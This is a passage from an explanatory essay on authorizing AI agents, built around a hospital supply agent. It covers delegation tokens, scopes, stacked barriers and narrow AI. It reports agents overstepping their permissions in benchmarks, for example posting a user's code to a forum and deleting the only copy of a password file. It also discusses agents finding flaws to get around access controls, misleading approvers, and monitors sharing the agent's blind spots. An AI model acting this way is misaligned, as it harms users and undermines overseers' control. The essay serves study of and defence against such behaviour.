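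One remedy is *confinement*, Saltzer and Schroeder's term for letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it. The hospital could let the agent read mail but replace its outgoing mail with an order form that accepts only a product code and a quantity. The agent could no longer forward a letter, but its orders would still unavoidably reveal some information, because a wholesaler that receives an unusually large order for an antibiotic can guess that the hospital has an outbreak.

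### A credential for a delegate

A quick way to give an agent access is to lend it a person's password. The agent can then reach everything that person can, and the service it logs in to can't tell which of them is acting. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the agent its own credential. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that can, for example, let a traveler's online calendar read her itinerary from an airline.

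At the hospital, their scheme would work roughly as follows. The chief pharmacist logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms her identity, and registers the supply agent there. She then signs a *delegation token*, which identifies her and the agent and states what the agent may do and when that permission ends. The agent presents the token with each order. The wholesaler's software checks the token's signature and scope, and can reject any order outside that scope.

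The token also notifies the wholesaler of the $20,000 cap, which reduces the hospital's risk from apparent authority.

Writing the scope is the harder problem. South and colleagues distinguish *resource scoping*, which lists the files and tools an agent may use, from *task scoping*, which describes the work it may do. Ordinary software can reliably enforce a list of resources. If a folder is read-only for the agent, the agent can't write to it, even if something it reads persuades it to try. A task such as "keep the wards supplied" doesn't translate as easily into a list of resources, and these lists can become very long and need rewriting for each new system.

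Plain language can describe tasks, but the model then has to interpret the description. People may disagree about what counts as "sensitive data", and two instructions may conflict. South and colleagues conclude that natural language is too unreliable to use by itself.

One proposal is for a person to write the limits in plain language and have a model translate them into a formal list. The person corrects the list, and ordinary software enforces it. For example, a user grants access to a project's folders but excludes any with financial information. The model finds a folder called "financials2023" and marks it as forbidden on the list. If someone later tricks the agent, it can misuse only what the list allows.

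The translation could easily go wrong. If someone had saved a budget in the project's main folder, the model might miss it, and so might a reviewer who sees only folder names. South and colleagues leave testing such translations to future work. Even a perfect list has the same gap as the police database in *Van Buren*, because it can control which records the agent opens but not the purpose for which it opens them.

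### Asking a person, or approving a plan

The software can also refer doubtful requests to a person, so the hospital does not have to foresee every case. But if the agent sends the chief pharmacist 200 requests a day and she spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take 100 minutes. She will probably start to approve requests without reading them. NIST's *Back to the Future* compares this with an attack in which criminals keep sending someone login notifications until the person approves one to make the notifications stop.

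NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce requests. The chief pharmacist might approve a plan to read a wholesaler's quote, copy the price, and order 500 bags of saline if each costs less than $4. If the software allows only those steps, the quote can affect the price but can't add a step, such as forwarding a letter. This keeps the hospital's instruction separate from the outsider's text, which is the separation Tymshare's compiler needed. A wholesaler could still get an order by quoting a false price.

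This protection makes the agent less useful. If the wholesaler replies that saline is sold out and offers a good substitute, the agent can't accept it without a new approval. A plan that allowed substitutes would let the agent finish more tasks, but would also give the wholesaler's text more influence over what the agent does.

### Unfinished standards

OAuth suits agents poorly without changes. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and gives authority directly to a single program. But an agent may work overnight and pass parts of a job to other agents. Developers who use OAuth unchanged end up letting the agent impersonate the user or giving it a key with very broad access. The survey describes one improvement, a vault that stores the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them.

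If the supply agent asks a second agent to compare prices, the second agent should be able to read the prices but not place orders. A wholesaler also needs a way to trace the second agent's authority back to the chief pharmacist. According to *AI Identity*, both NIST and the industry regard the lack of a standard format for such chains of delegation as an obstacle to companies' use of agents.

NIST published ten principles for agent identity on October 27, 2026, after receiving more than 600 responses to its February paper. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, under these principles, agents should have their own identities and only minimal, temporary access, and what an agent may do should be kept separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and it hasn't yet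 published its practical guide.

Other efforts are at a similar stage. On October 20, the page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed security controls for agents among its proposed uses. (A September order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title covers ordinary AI systems.) OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* reports that a draft on agent authorization, submitted to the internet standards body IETF, is a work in progress.

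### Gates and more capable delegates

By the best-effort test, a gate is a capability limit only for a delegate that can't get past it, so classifying a gate requires knowing which delegate it is for. The software that enforces the $20,000 cap might stop a stock clerk however hard he tried, but a model that is good at finding software flaws might get past it. If the hospital replaced a weak model with a strong one, the cap could go back to being only a rule, even if the ordering software stayed the same.

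The main objection to relying on access limits is that an agent may find ways around them. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit vulnerabilities or pick up credentials that someone left behind. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advise companies to design controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses. Four AI companies had disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized actions by agents since July, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, though an unauthorized action doesn't necessarily involve bypassing an access limit.

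Flaws that open paths around a system's intended limits are an old problem. The course notes *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quote the two engineers as saying that such flaws occur even in systems built for security. The engineers knew of no complete method for keeping flaws out of large general-purpose systems.

#### Barriers that skill doesn't weaken much

Some barriers hold against even a very skilled delegate. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. At a trillion guesses per second, trying them all would take about 10^19 years, and if the encryption is sound, a more intelligent delegate could do little to shorten the search. It would do better to look for a copy of the key. NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, so the hospital has to store the key securely as well as choose a long one.

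The hospital can also remove a connection. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term *complete isolation* for a system whose compartments can't exchange any information or control. The opioid cabinet comes close to this, because the agent has no link to its lock and so has no flawed software to exploit. This is the most convincing reply to the objection, provided the link really is absent. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with a partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the live internet.

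Isolation makes an agent less useful, however, when its work requires a connection. If the supply agent couldn't contact its wholesalers, it could only write a shopping list for a person to order from. Its requests would still reach the wholesalers through that person, and the agent might mislead her.

Another reply is *formal verification*, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. Small programs are much easier to verify than large ones, so it makes sense to put the spending check in a small program that every order must pass through.

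Verification can rule out many flaws in a gate, but it can't show that the specification includes every check the hospital needs. The hospital could prove that its software never accepts a single order above $20,000 without the pharmacist's code and still have forgotten to cap the monthly total. The proof would also depend on the hardware working correctly and on nobody giving the code away.

#### What an imperfect gate is worth

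A gate that a delegate could get past is still useful. It stops honest mistakes and shows a well-intentioned delegate exactly where the limit is. It also makes a breach easier to interpret. An agent that places a $25,000 order through software with no cap may have miscounted. If the agent had to tamper with the software to place the order, carelessness is a much less likely explanation.

How strict the gates should be depends partly on how much usefulness the principal will give up. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* explains that the joint guidance from May recommends starting agents on lower-risk tasks. This seems sensible for a hospital that is new to agents, but many of the most valuable tasks need broad access, and a hospital that saves money when its agent reorders gloves will soon want it to handle blood products too.

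### Stacked barriers

If one barrier might fail, adding more can reduce the chance that an agent gets past all of them. For example, if an agent has a 10% chance of getting past each of three barriers, and the barriers fail independently, its chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Independence means that getting past one barrier says nothing about the agent's chances at the next. In general, the probability of getting past barriers A and B is

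P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

A company that tests two barriers separately learns the probability that an agent gets past each one, P(A) and P(B). Multiplying them gives the probability that the agent gets past both only if P(B given A) equals P(B). This is often false, because an agent that has beaten one barrier is likely to have skills that help it beat the other.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has a general skill that defeats every barrier, and that without this skill it gets past each barrier independently about 5.3% of the time. Each barrier tested alone still fails 10% of the time, as before, but stacking them helps far less.

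| Number of barriers | Chance all fail if independent | Chance all fail with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

With the shared weakness, three barriers are about 50 times as likely to fail together as the simple multiplication suggests, and a fourth adds almost no protection. The numbers are invented, but the chance that all the barriers fail can never be lower than the chance that the agent has the general skill.

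Barriers against human thieves were probably closer to independent, because human skill is narrow. A capable AI agent could use one skill against many barriers. Skill at finding software flaws might help it against the ordering system, the login page and the program that records its actions. Skill at persuasion might work on the pharmacist who approves large orders, the help desk that resets passwords and the nurse with the badge. If the hospital also uses a copy of the same model to monitor the agent, the monitor may well miss whatever the agent misunderstands.

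Barriers therefore protect better when they depend on different things, such as a physical lock, a well-kept key, and a person who never communicates with the agent. A related idea in Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one because different people can hold the keys. The hospital could require codes from both the chief pharmacist and the finance director for any order above $20,000. This adds real protection if both check the stock figures themselves, but if they rely on a summary that the agent wrote, one misleading summary could get the agent both codes.

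## Whether a generally capable system can be kept narrow

Most human experts are good at one thing and mediocre at the rest, because skill transfers poorly between fields. If developers could build AI delegates like that, principals would have less need to hide facts from them or restrict their access to tools. People doubt this approach for three reasons, which they often conflate. Some think a strong AI system can't be narrow. Others think it can, but would be too limited to be worth having. Still others think general systems would drive it out of the market.

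### Strong single-purpose systems

Developers have already built some strong, narrow systems. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model, predicts the shapes that proteins fold into. It earned the company's head, Demis Hassabis, a share of a Nobel prize in 2024 (The Economist, *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*). AlphaFold outputs only molecular structures, so no one could make it forge an email. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else.

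These jobs, however, are unusually self-contained. A protein's measured shape or the result of a game gives the developer a definite answer to train on, whereas an instruction like "keep the wards supplied" does not. For more open-ended work, the best systems are mostly general. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best models for mathematics and coding also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking. Developers who want a specialized system usually fine-tune a general one.

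Their experiments with small neural networks suggest one reason. Each network received strings of 64 ones and zeros. In each of four easy tasks, it had to work out whether a particular set of four digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The hard task was to do the same for all 16 of those digits together. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard task alone had learned it after two billion examples. Of 40 networks trained on the easy and hard tasks together, 27 learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples.

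The networks probably learned to solve the easy tasks and then combined the answers. If real skills build on each other in this way, a developer may have to train a model broadly to make it good at something specific. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and note that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

A developer could also train a model broadly and then remove the capabilities it doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two separate hard tasks, removing the neurons that mattered least to one task. A little more training could often bring back some of the ability to do the other task, because the two tasks shared neurons. When the researchers trained these small networks with a penalty that pushed them to use fewer neurons before removing any, the unwanted ability did not come back.

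Michaud and colleagues also cut down a language model with about a billion parameters to specialize it in Python code. After some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The model apparently had no distinct set of "Python neurons" to keep. They did not test whether the smaller model had lost its other skills, so the experiment shows that cutting is imprecise but does not show how narrow the model became.

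### A general factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how far a single number can summarize a model's results. If x₁, x₂ and so on are its scores on the various benchmarks, the number is a weighted sum:

g = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The analysis chooses weights whose squares add up to 1 and that make g vary as much as possible from model to model. Epoch AI found that g accounts for about half of the variation in the scores. The main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for a set of very hard mathematics problems to 0.30 for a set of science questions. A model with a high g therefore tends to be better at everything on the list.

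Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. It was 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

These figures don't prove that one underlying ability produces all the others. In a group of children aged 3 to 15, taller ones generally know more words, but only because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Newer AI models likewise tend to be better at most things, so comparing old and new models will show high correlations even if developers improved each skill separately. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem.

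Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the pattern. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer can only raise or lower performance on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores.

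If skills are linked because of how the world works, a developer can't make the hospital's agent better at handling shortages without also making it better at things the hospital forbids. If the link is contingent, the developer could leave out the forbidden skills by not working on them. Current models would then be general mainly because general models sell well.

Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent view in the uneven abilities of current models. After removing the general factor, it found a second, much weaker pattern in which strength at agent tasks went with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fit this pattern best were all versions of Claude, which Anthropic built with a focus on coding agents. The pattern was only borderline significant, so it could be partly noise.

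Other researchers disagree about how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), while another from the same year found only one. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes that psychologists use "general intelligence" for correlations between abilities, not for the number of abilities someone has. A model could therefore have very many skills without any general factor behind them, and its principal would still have to worry about all of them.

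### Mythos Preview's skill at breaking software

A case from April 2026 looks more like the deep world. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and wrote *exploits*, programs that take advantage of such flaws. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

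Anthropic's Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with the later Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times. A month before, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Anyone who had relied on that gap to keep an agent harmless would have lost the protection with the next upgrade.

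This is Anthropic's own account, and even if the model was "not explicitly trained" for hacking, its training text may well have included a good deal about computer security. Outside evidence supports part of the account. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skill, mostly at writing exploits. The evidence that it was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws was less certain, because companies also began spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

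#### Why skills are harder to remove than facts

Developers can filter out documents that state particular facts, but no separate set of documents contains the skill of finding software flaws.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The code checked where a range of data ended but not where it began. This seemed harmless, because an attacker would need a number both low enough to pass one test and high enough to pass another to exploit it. But the computer stored these numbers in a limited space, so a sufficiently distant value could overflow it and pass both tests. To find the flaw, the model had to read the code closely, notice an unstated assumption and work out what would happen if it were false, and a programmer has to do the same to fix it.

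Such skills are hard to suppress because improvements in reliability at each step compound over a long task. Suppose an attack takes 10 steps, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8^10). If better reasoning raises the model's success rate at each step to 95%, the attack succeeds about 60% of the time, even though nobody taught the model to carry out attacks.

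To bring the attack's success rate back down to 1% by weakening the same general skills, the developer would have to lower the success rate at each step to about 63%. A three-step repair that used those skills would then succeed only 25% of the time, down from 86%. These numbers are invented, and a real attack may also need some specialized techniques that a developer could filter out. But the more an attack relies on ordinary competence, the more useful ability the developer has to give up. Anthropic's attempt to reduce cyber skill in Opus 4.7, which had no clear effect on its public scores, is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

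### Bostrom's dilemma

Bostrom described the loss of usefulness as one side of a dilemma. If developers limit an AI's intellect or information too little, it may still be clever enough to escape their other controls, but if they set the limits too tightly, it won't be able to do much that ordinary software can't.

The dilemma depends on how much ability a job requires and how much ability makes a system dangerous. A developer can build a system that is both useful and safe only if the first amount is less than the second. Reordering gloves requires little ability, so a simple program will do. Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, which people would want for problems that no human can solve. Solving those problems could easily require more ability than it takes to make a system dangerous.

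Both thresholds also depend on the system's surroundings. A system that can only display a forecast needs more skill to cause harm than one that has the hospital's passwords, so removing access raises d, but it may also make the job impossible.

A developer can escape the dilemma when useful and dangerous abilities are separate, so treating ability as a single quantity can make the dilemma look worse than it is. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures far better than any person but has no ability to deceive anyone. The dilemma is hardest to escape when the same ability is both useful and dangerous, as with finding software flaws.

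### Services, tools and predictors

Several proposals try to make AI both capable and safe by restricting its tasks, its means of acting or its goals, without limiting what it knows.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes *comprehensive AI services*, in which developers would build many services that each perform a bounded task, instead of one agent that can do everything. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could eventually cover almost any work. Drexler's example is translation. It benefits from broad knowledge of the world, but the task ends when the system has produced the text, so a translator that knows a lot about banking has no need to move money.

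Drexler warns that people could still misuse the services or use them to build dangerous agents. His proposal also fits less well with how developers now work, since a company that wants a translation service will probably adapt a general language model. If rewording a request is enough to make that service plan a burglary, the service only tends to stick to translation and is still capable of other tasks.

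Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the related idea of *tool AI* in the early 2010s. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Karnofsky's comparison with Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would calculate the best action in the same way and then carry it out.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a newer case for tools in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, so developers should build systems that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold lacks generality and autonomy, while a very knowledgeable adviser that can't act without a person lacks only autonomy. This approach gives developers more freedom than requiring systems to have narrow knowledge, but the adviser might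 still persuade someone to act for it.

#### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls *Scientist AI*. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes a system without goals or memory that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. Its knowledge could be very broad. LawZero holds that understanding of any depth or scope can be separated from preferences about what happens in the world.

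*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team Bengio led, presents the safety argument for Scientist AI. An ordinary language model could pick up unwanted goals from imitating human writing in pretraining, or from fine-tuning that rewards it for pleasing people. Scientist AI would learn to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it could explain what people write without adopting their aims. Its training would also never reward it for the effects of its answers.

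To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to mislead people consistently across many separate answers. Its training gives it no reason to do so and penalizes the inaccurate probabilities it would have to report. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarizes the conclusion that, under stated assumptions, training a predictor this way is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor.

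The last exception matters because such an agent would be fairly simple to build. A program could ask the predictor how likely each of 1,000 possible actions was to achieve some goal, then carry out the most promising one. Every answer might be honest, but the program would still pursue the goal. LawZero would put actions in separate code with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. Someone with a copy of the predictor who wanted an unrestricted agent could leave the guardrail out.

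LawZero plans to use its predictor first to supervise other companies' agents. Before the hospital's agent placed an order, the predictor would estimate the probability that the order would cause harm, and the software would block the order if this probability exceeded a limit such as 1%. Unlike the hospital's spending cap, this check could take context into account, but it would only be as good as the predictor's estimates.

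Scientist AI has more funding than a year ago, but it is still a research project. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for LawZero. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction. The July paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions, but the safety case remains mostly theoretical until someone runs them on a large model.

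### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Gwern argues that even safe and useful tools will lose to agents, partly because people slow the tools down. If the hospital's system takes 60 minutes to prepare an order and the chief pharmacist takes five to check it, skipping the check saves only 8% of the total time. If a faster model prepares the order in one minute, the same check takes up five of the six minutes, and skipping it makes the process six times as fast. As AI gets faster, keeping a person involved slows the process by a larger proportion.

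Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn. A supply system that can ask wholesalers about their stock will probably forecast a shortage better than one that can only read yesterday's deliveries. An agent can do anything a tool can by answering a question and taking no other action, so it should do at least as well as a tool once it has enough experience to know when acting helps.

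This shows that an agent can match a tool, but not that it will do much better. Language models learn much of what they know in pretraining, when they only predict text, and for many questions a good prediction is enough. A principal may also accept somewhat worse results to reduce risk.

*Tools want to become agents* raises a different problem. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, and the tool is the most capable resource available, the best plan may be to let it act. A person would still have to approve the plan, but might find it hard to refuse if every alternative looked worse.

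Drexler thinks competition puts less pressure on people to hand over the most important decisions. He accepts that markets and battlefields reward quick reactions, which may lead people to hand over tactical control. But he argues that strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, and that people can evaluate advice before acting on it. This is plausible for a decision to build a new hospital, but it applies less well to the small, frequent decisions that make up much delegated work.

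Developers want to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that users want them too and that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent anyway. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work is "irresistible". He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the predictor would first help companies monitor their existing agents, and that LawZero would then use the same principles to design safe agents. He therefore doesn't expect predictors alone to meet demand.

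Competition doesn't always favor generality, though. A small specialized model is usually cheaper to run, and a hospital that only wants to forecast its use of gloves has little reason to pay for a general one. Epoch AI cites Cursor's Tab, which completes programmers' code, as a specialized model that is still prominent. Narrow systems seem likely to survive where the task stays the same and mistakes are easy to measure. Gwern concedes that law can protect them too, although he expects the competitive pressure to remain.

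One company's restraint, such as Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos Preview, may not last long if rivals catch up. According to Epoch AI, by June OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was very close in cyber skill to an early version of Mythos Preview, but clearly behind the version Anthropic gave to selected partners.

### Delegates chosen for their judgment

The hospital wanted an agent that could cope with surprises. During a shortage, a wholesaler might offer a different antibiotic and promise more of the usual one on Friday. The agent has to judge which patients could safely take the substitute, whether the promise is believable, and whether to wake the chief pharmacist. An agent that can judge these things could probably also choose a dose or write the pharmacist a misleading report.

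The hospital can't avoid this by listing what the agent needs to know and removing the rest, because it wants the agent for situations that nobody has listed. An agent that judges substitutes for antibiotics doesn't need to know how to make a virus more dangerous, so the hospital would lose little if the agent's developer had filtered that out. But most of the abilities that would let the agent misuse its job are ones it needs to do the job well.

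The hospital could instead divide the work, as Drexler suggests. One service would forecast demand, another would list substitutes, and the chief pharmacist would decide what to buy. Neither service would need broad judgment, because she would supply it. If the hospital later wanted to save her time by automating that decision, the new system would have to weigh the forecast against the list and notice when both were wrong, which would require the broad judgment that the two services didn't need.

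The hospital could instead keep the agent as an adviser with no power to place orders, but then the pharmacist would have to be awake to act on its advice. If the hospital wants the shortage dealt with at 3 a.m. without her, it has to give one system both the judgment and the means to act, and rely on permissions to prevent much of what the system must not do.

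## How well AI agents keep to the permissions they are given

Permissions protect the hospital only if its supply agent keeps to them. AI companies train their models to stay within their permissions, and in 2026 several research teams measured how often agents do.

### Whose instructions count

An agent's authorization usually comes from several parties. The company that trained the model sets general rules, the business that deploys it writes a system prompt, and the person using it makes a request. These instructions can conflict, so the agent needs a way to rank them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions mainly by who gives them.

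| Level | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, and nobody can override it | Never help anyone make a biological weapon |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary it by product or type of user | Extra rules for users under 18 |
| Developer | The business that builds on the model | Ask before placing any order over $20,000 |
| User | The person making the request | Find out whether the saline has arrived |
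| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context alone can change | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Web pages, quoted text and the output of tools | An instruction in a wholesaler's email |

(What most people call a system prompt belongs at the developer level here, because OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages.)

The model is supposed to gather every instruction that might apply, then drop any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, are replaced by a later one at the same level, or look like mistakes. If a nurse tells the agent to order $30,000 of saline without asking anyone, the hospital's cap overrides that instruction. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

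A request can also conflict with the evident purpose of a higher-priority instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business sets up the model as an assistant for a recipe app, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The business's prompt doesn't mention sports, but the model should still steer the user back to cooking.

The bottom row of the table is meant to protect against prompt injection. The agent may use information from a wholesaler's email, but it may not follow instructions in such an email unless someone with authority has told it to. This is only a rule, so it depends on the model recognizing which text it applies to.

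### Scope and asking first

OpenAI has further rules for agents that work through many steps on their own. The agent and its user should share a clear understanding of which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or disturb, and when it must stop and ask. The agent must keep to this scope even when going beyond it seems to benefit the user. If it can't finish the job within the scope, it should say so and ask for a wider one.

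Every scope must have a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The agent may not hack, deceive, acquire resources or start other agents unless someone has explicitly authorized it to, and any agents it starts must work under the same scope.

In one example, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline and asks whether they are right. In another, a user wants to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them instead so the user can get them back. The general idea is to prefer reversible steps and to ask before taking steps that could have serious consequences.

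OpenAI also warns against asking so often that users approve everything automatically, so the agent has to judge which questions are worth the interruption.

The agent is also not supposed to act on its own view of what is right. If the hospital's agent saw signs that a pharmacist was stealing opioids, it should not contact the police on its own, since OpenAI explicitly rules out whistleblowing by its models. In some cases an outside report would presumably be right. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends the general policy by arguing that if models chose what to obey based on the good of society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

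### How training instills compliance

Models follow such a ranking only because they are fine-tuned to. Typically, the developer gives the model many tasks, some with conflicting instructions, and rewards responses that follow the rules. OpenAI also uses *deliberative alignment*, which teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before it responds. Like refusal training, both methods change only what the model is inclined to do.

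OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec, for four reasons. Training can lag behind the latest version of the spec, it can accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and it can't cover every situation that comes up in real use. A model can also behave correctly in training for a reason the developer didn't intend.

This last problem is hard to notice. Suppose that in every training example where an agent should have asked first, a large sum of money was at stake. The model might learn to ask about large sums rather than to respect whatever limits its principal sets. The hospital's agent would then keep to the $20,000 cap but enter a prescription without asking, because no large sum is at stake.

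### How often agents overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how agents behave when only their authorization limits them. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and used language models to help expand these into AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks.

Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of acts that the user did not authorize. The test software leaves those acts possible, so they are in the set F ∖ P. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum. In the run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the agent found the correct fix, but in the process it posted some of the user's sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

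The team ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three *harnesses*, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working through a task. The agents did something unauthorized in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It was nearly the same as the overall rate, at 19.1%, in runs where the agent completed its task.

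Agents overstepped their permissions about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%), and no combination of model and harness showed a reliable change in either direction. These results don't support the idea that agents overstep out of carelessness and would stop if they reasoned more. Extra reasoning can help an agent notice a limit, but it can also lead the agent to conclude that the limit doesn't apply, or help it find another way to finish the job.

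Agents overstepped their permissions more often in ordinary circumstances than under attack. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when an outsider had planted a malicious instruction, and in 23.5% when the pressure was innocent, such as a vague request, an expired instruction still in the agent's memory or a permitted route with tedious extra steps. Developers now train models to resist planted instructions, which may explain part of the difference. The hospital's agent can therefore exceed its mandate even when nobody is trying to mislead it, for example by following a note from last winter's shortage permitting any brand of antibiotic.

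The agents were also not clearly more careful when an unauthorized act would do direct harm. In another 91 pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. That is too pessimistic for everyday work, because every task in the benchmark is based on a case in which an agent went wrong and puts some pressure on the agent. The figure may be too low in other respects, because the team counted only the unauthorized acts it had listed in advance and gave each run five minutes, which is too short to detect problems that develop over days.

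### Whether stating the limit helps

Agents might overstep because nobody has told them where the limit is. In May 2026, Qu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Overeager Coding Agents* by giving the agent each of 76 harmless programming tasks twice, once with a paragraph stating what the user consented to and once without it.

A paragraph stating an AI agent's limits seems to help keep the agent within them, but it is unclear how much. When the coding agent Claude Code ran on GLM-4.6, an older Z.ai model, it never overstepped with the paragraph and overstepped in 17.1% of chores without it. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, removing the paragraph raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%. But the researchers had hand-picked these chores for the comparison. In their main set of 500 scenarios, where the clarity of the limits varied along with four other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage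 points.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found that models can follow a written rule almost perfectly when the rule settles the question. Three models decided whether to act or ask in cases covered by an explicit policy, and they were right 97.3% to 100% of the time. In all six of their mistakes, they asked when they didn't need to.

So the hospital should write its limits down, but it can write down only the limits it thinks of. In an example from Qu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains junk files, project notes and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords to a live system. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords. A user who had remembered that file would have moved it or told the agent to leave it alone.

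The software around the model can matter more than the model. Qu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 on the 500 scenarios in several products. It overstepped in 27.7% of them in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues. Stopping to ask didn't obviously make OpenHands less useful. Averaged over the models it ran, OpenHands completed 74.8% of the tasks, against 69.9% for Claude Code, although the team left out OpenHands runs that timed out.

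The rates are probably somewhat too high. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the scoring software had flagged were false alarms, all of one type. These false alarms are far too few to explain the gap between the two products. A company that reads a model's score on such a test should therefore check which product the testers ran it in, since the same model may behave quite differently in the company's own product.

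### When the limit blocks the task

In Pochampally's cases with explicit rules, an agent could always obey by asking. Rules are harder to keep when obeying them means failing the task. Security researchers at the company dreadnode studied this situation in *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, September 2026). They built 30 penetration-testing tasks in which an agent has to recover a secret code from a practice system but can reach the code only by leaving its authorized scope.

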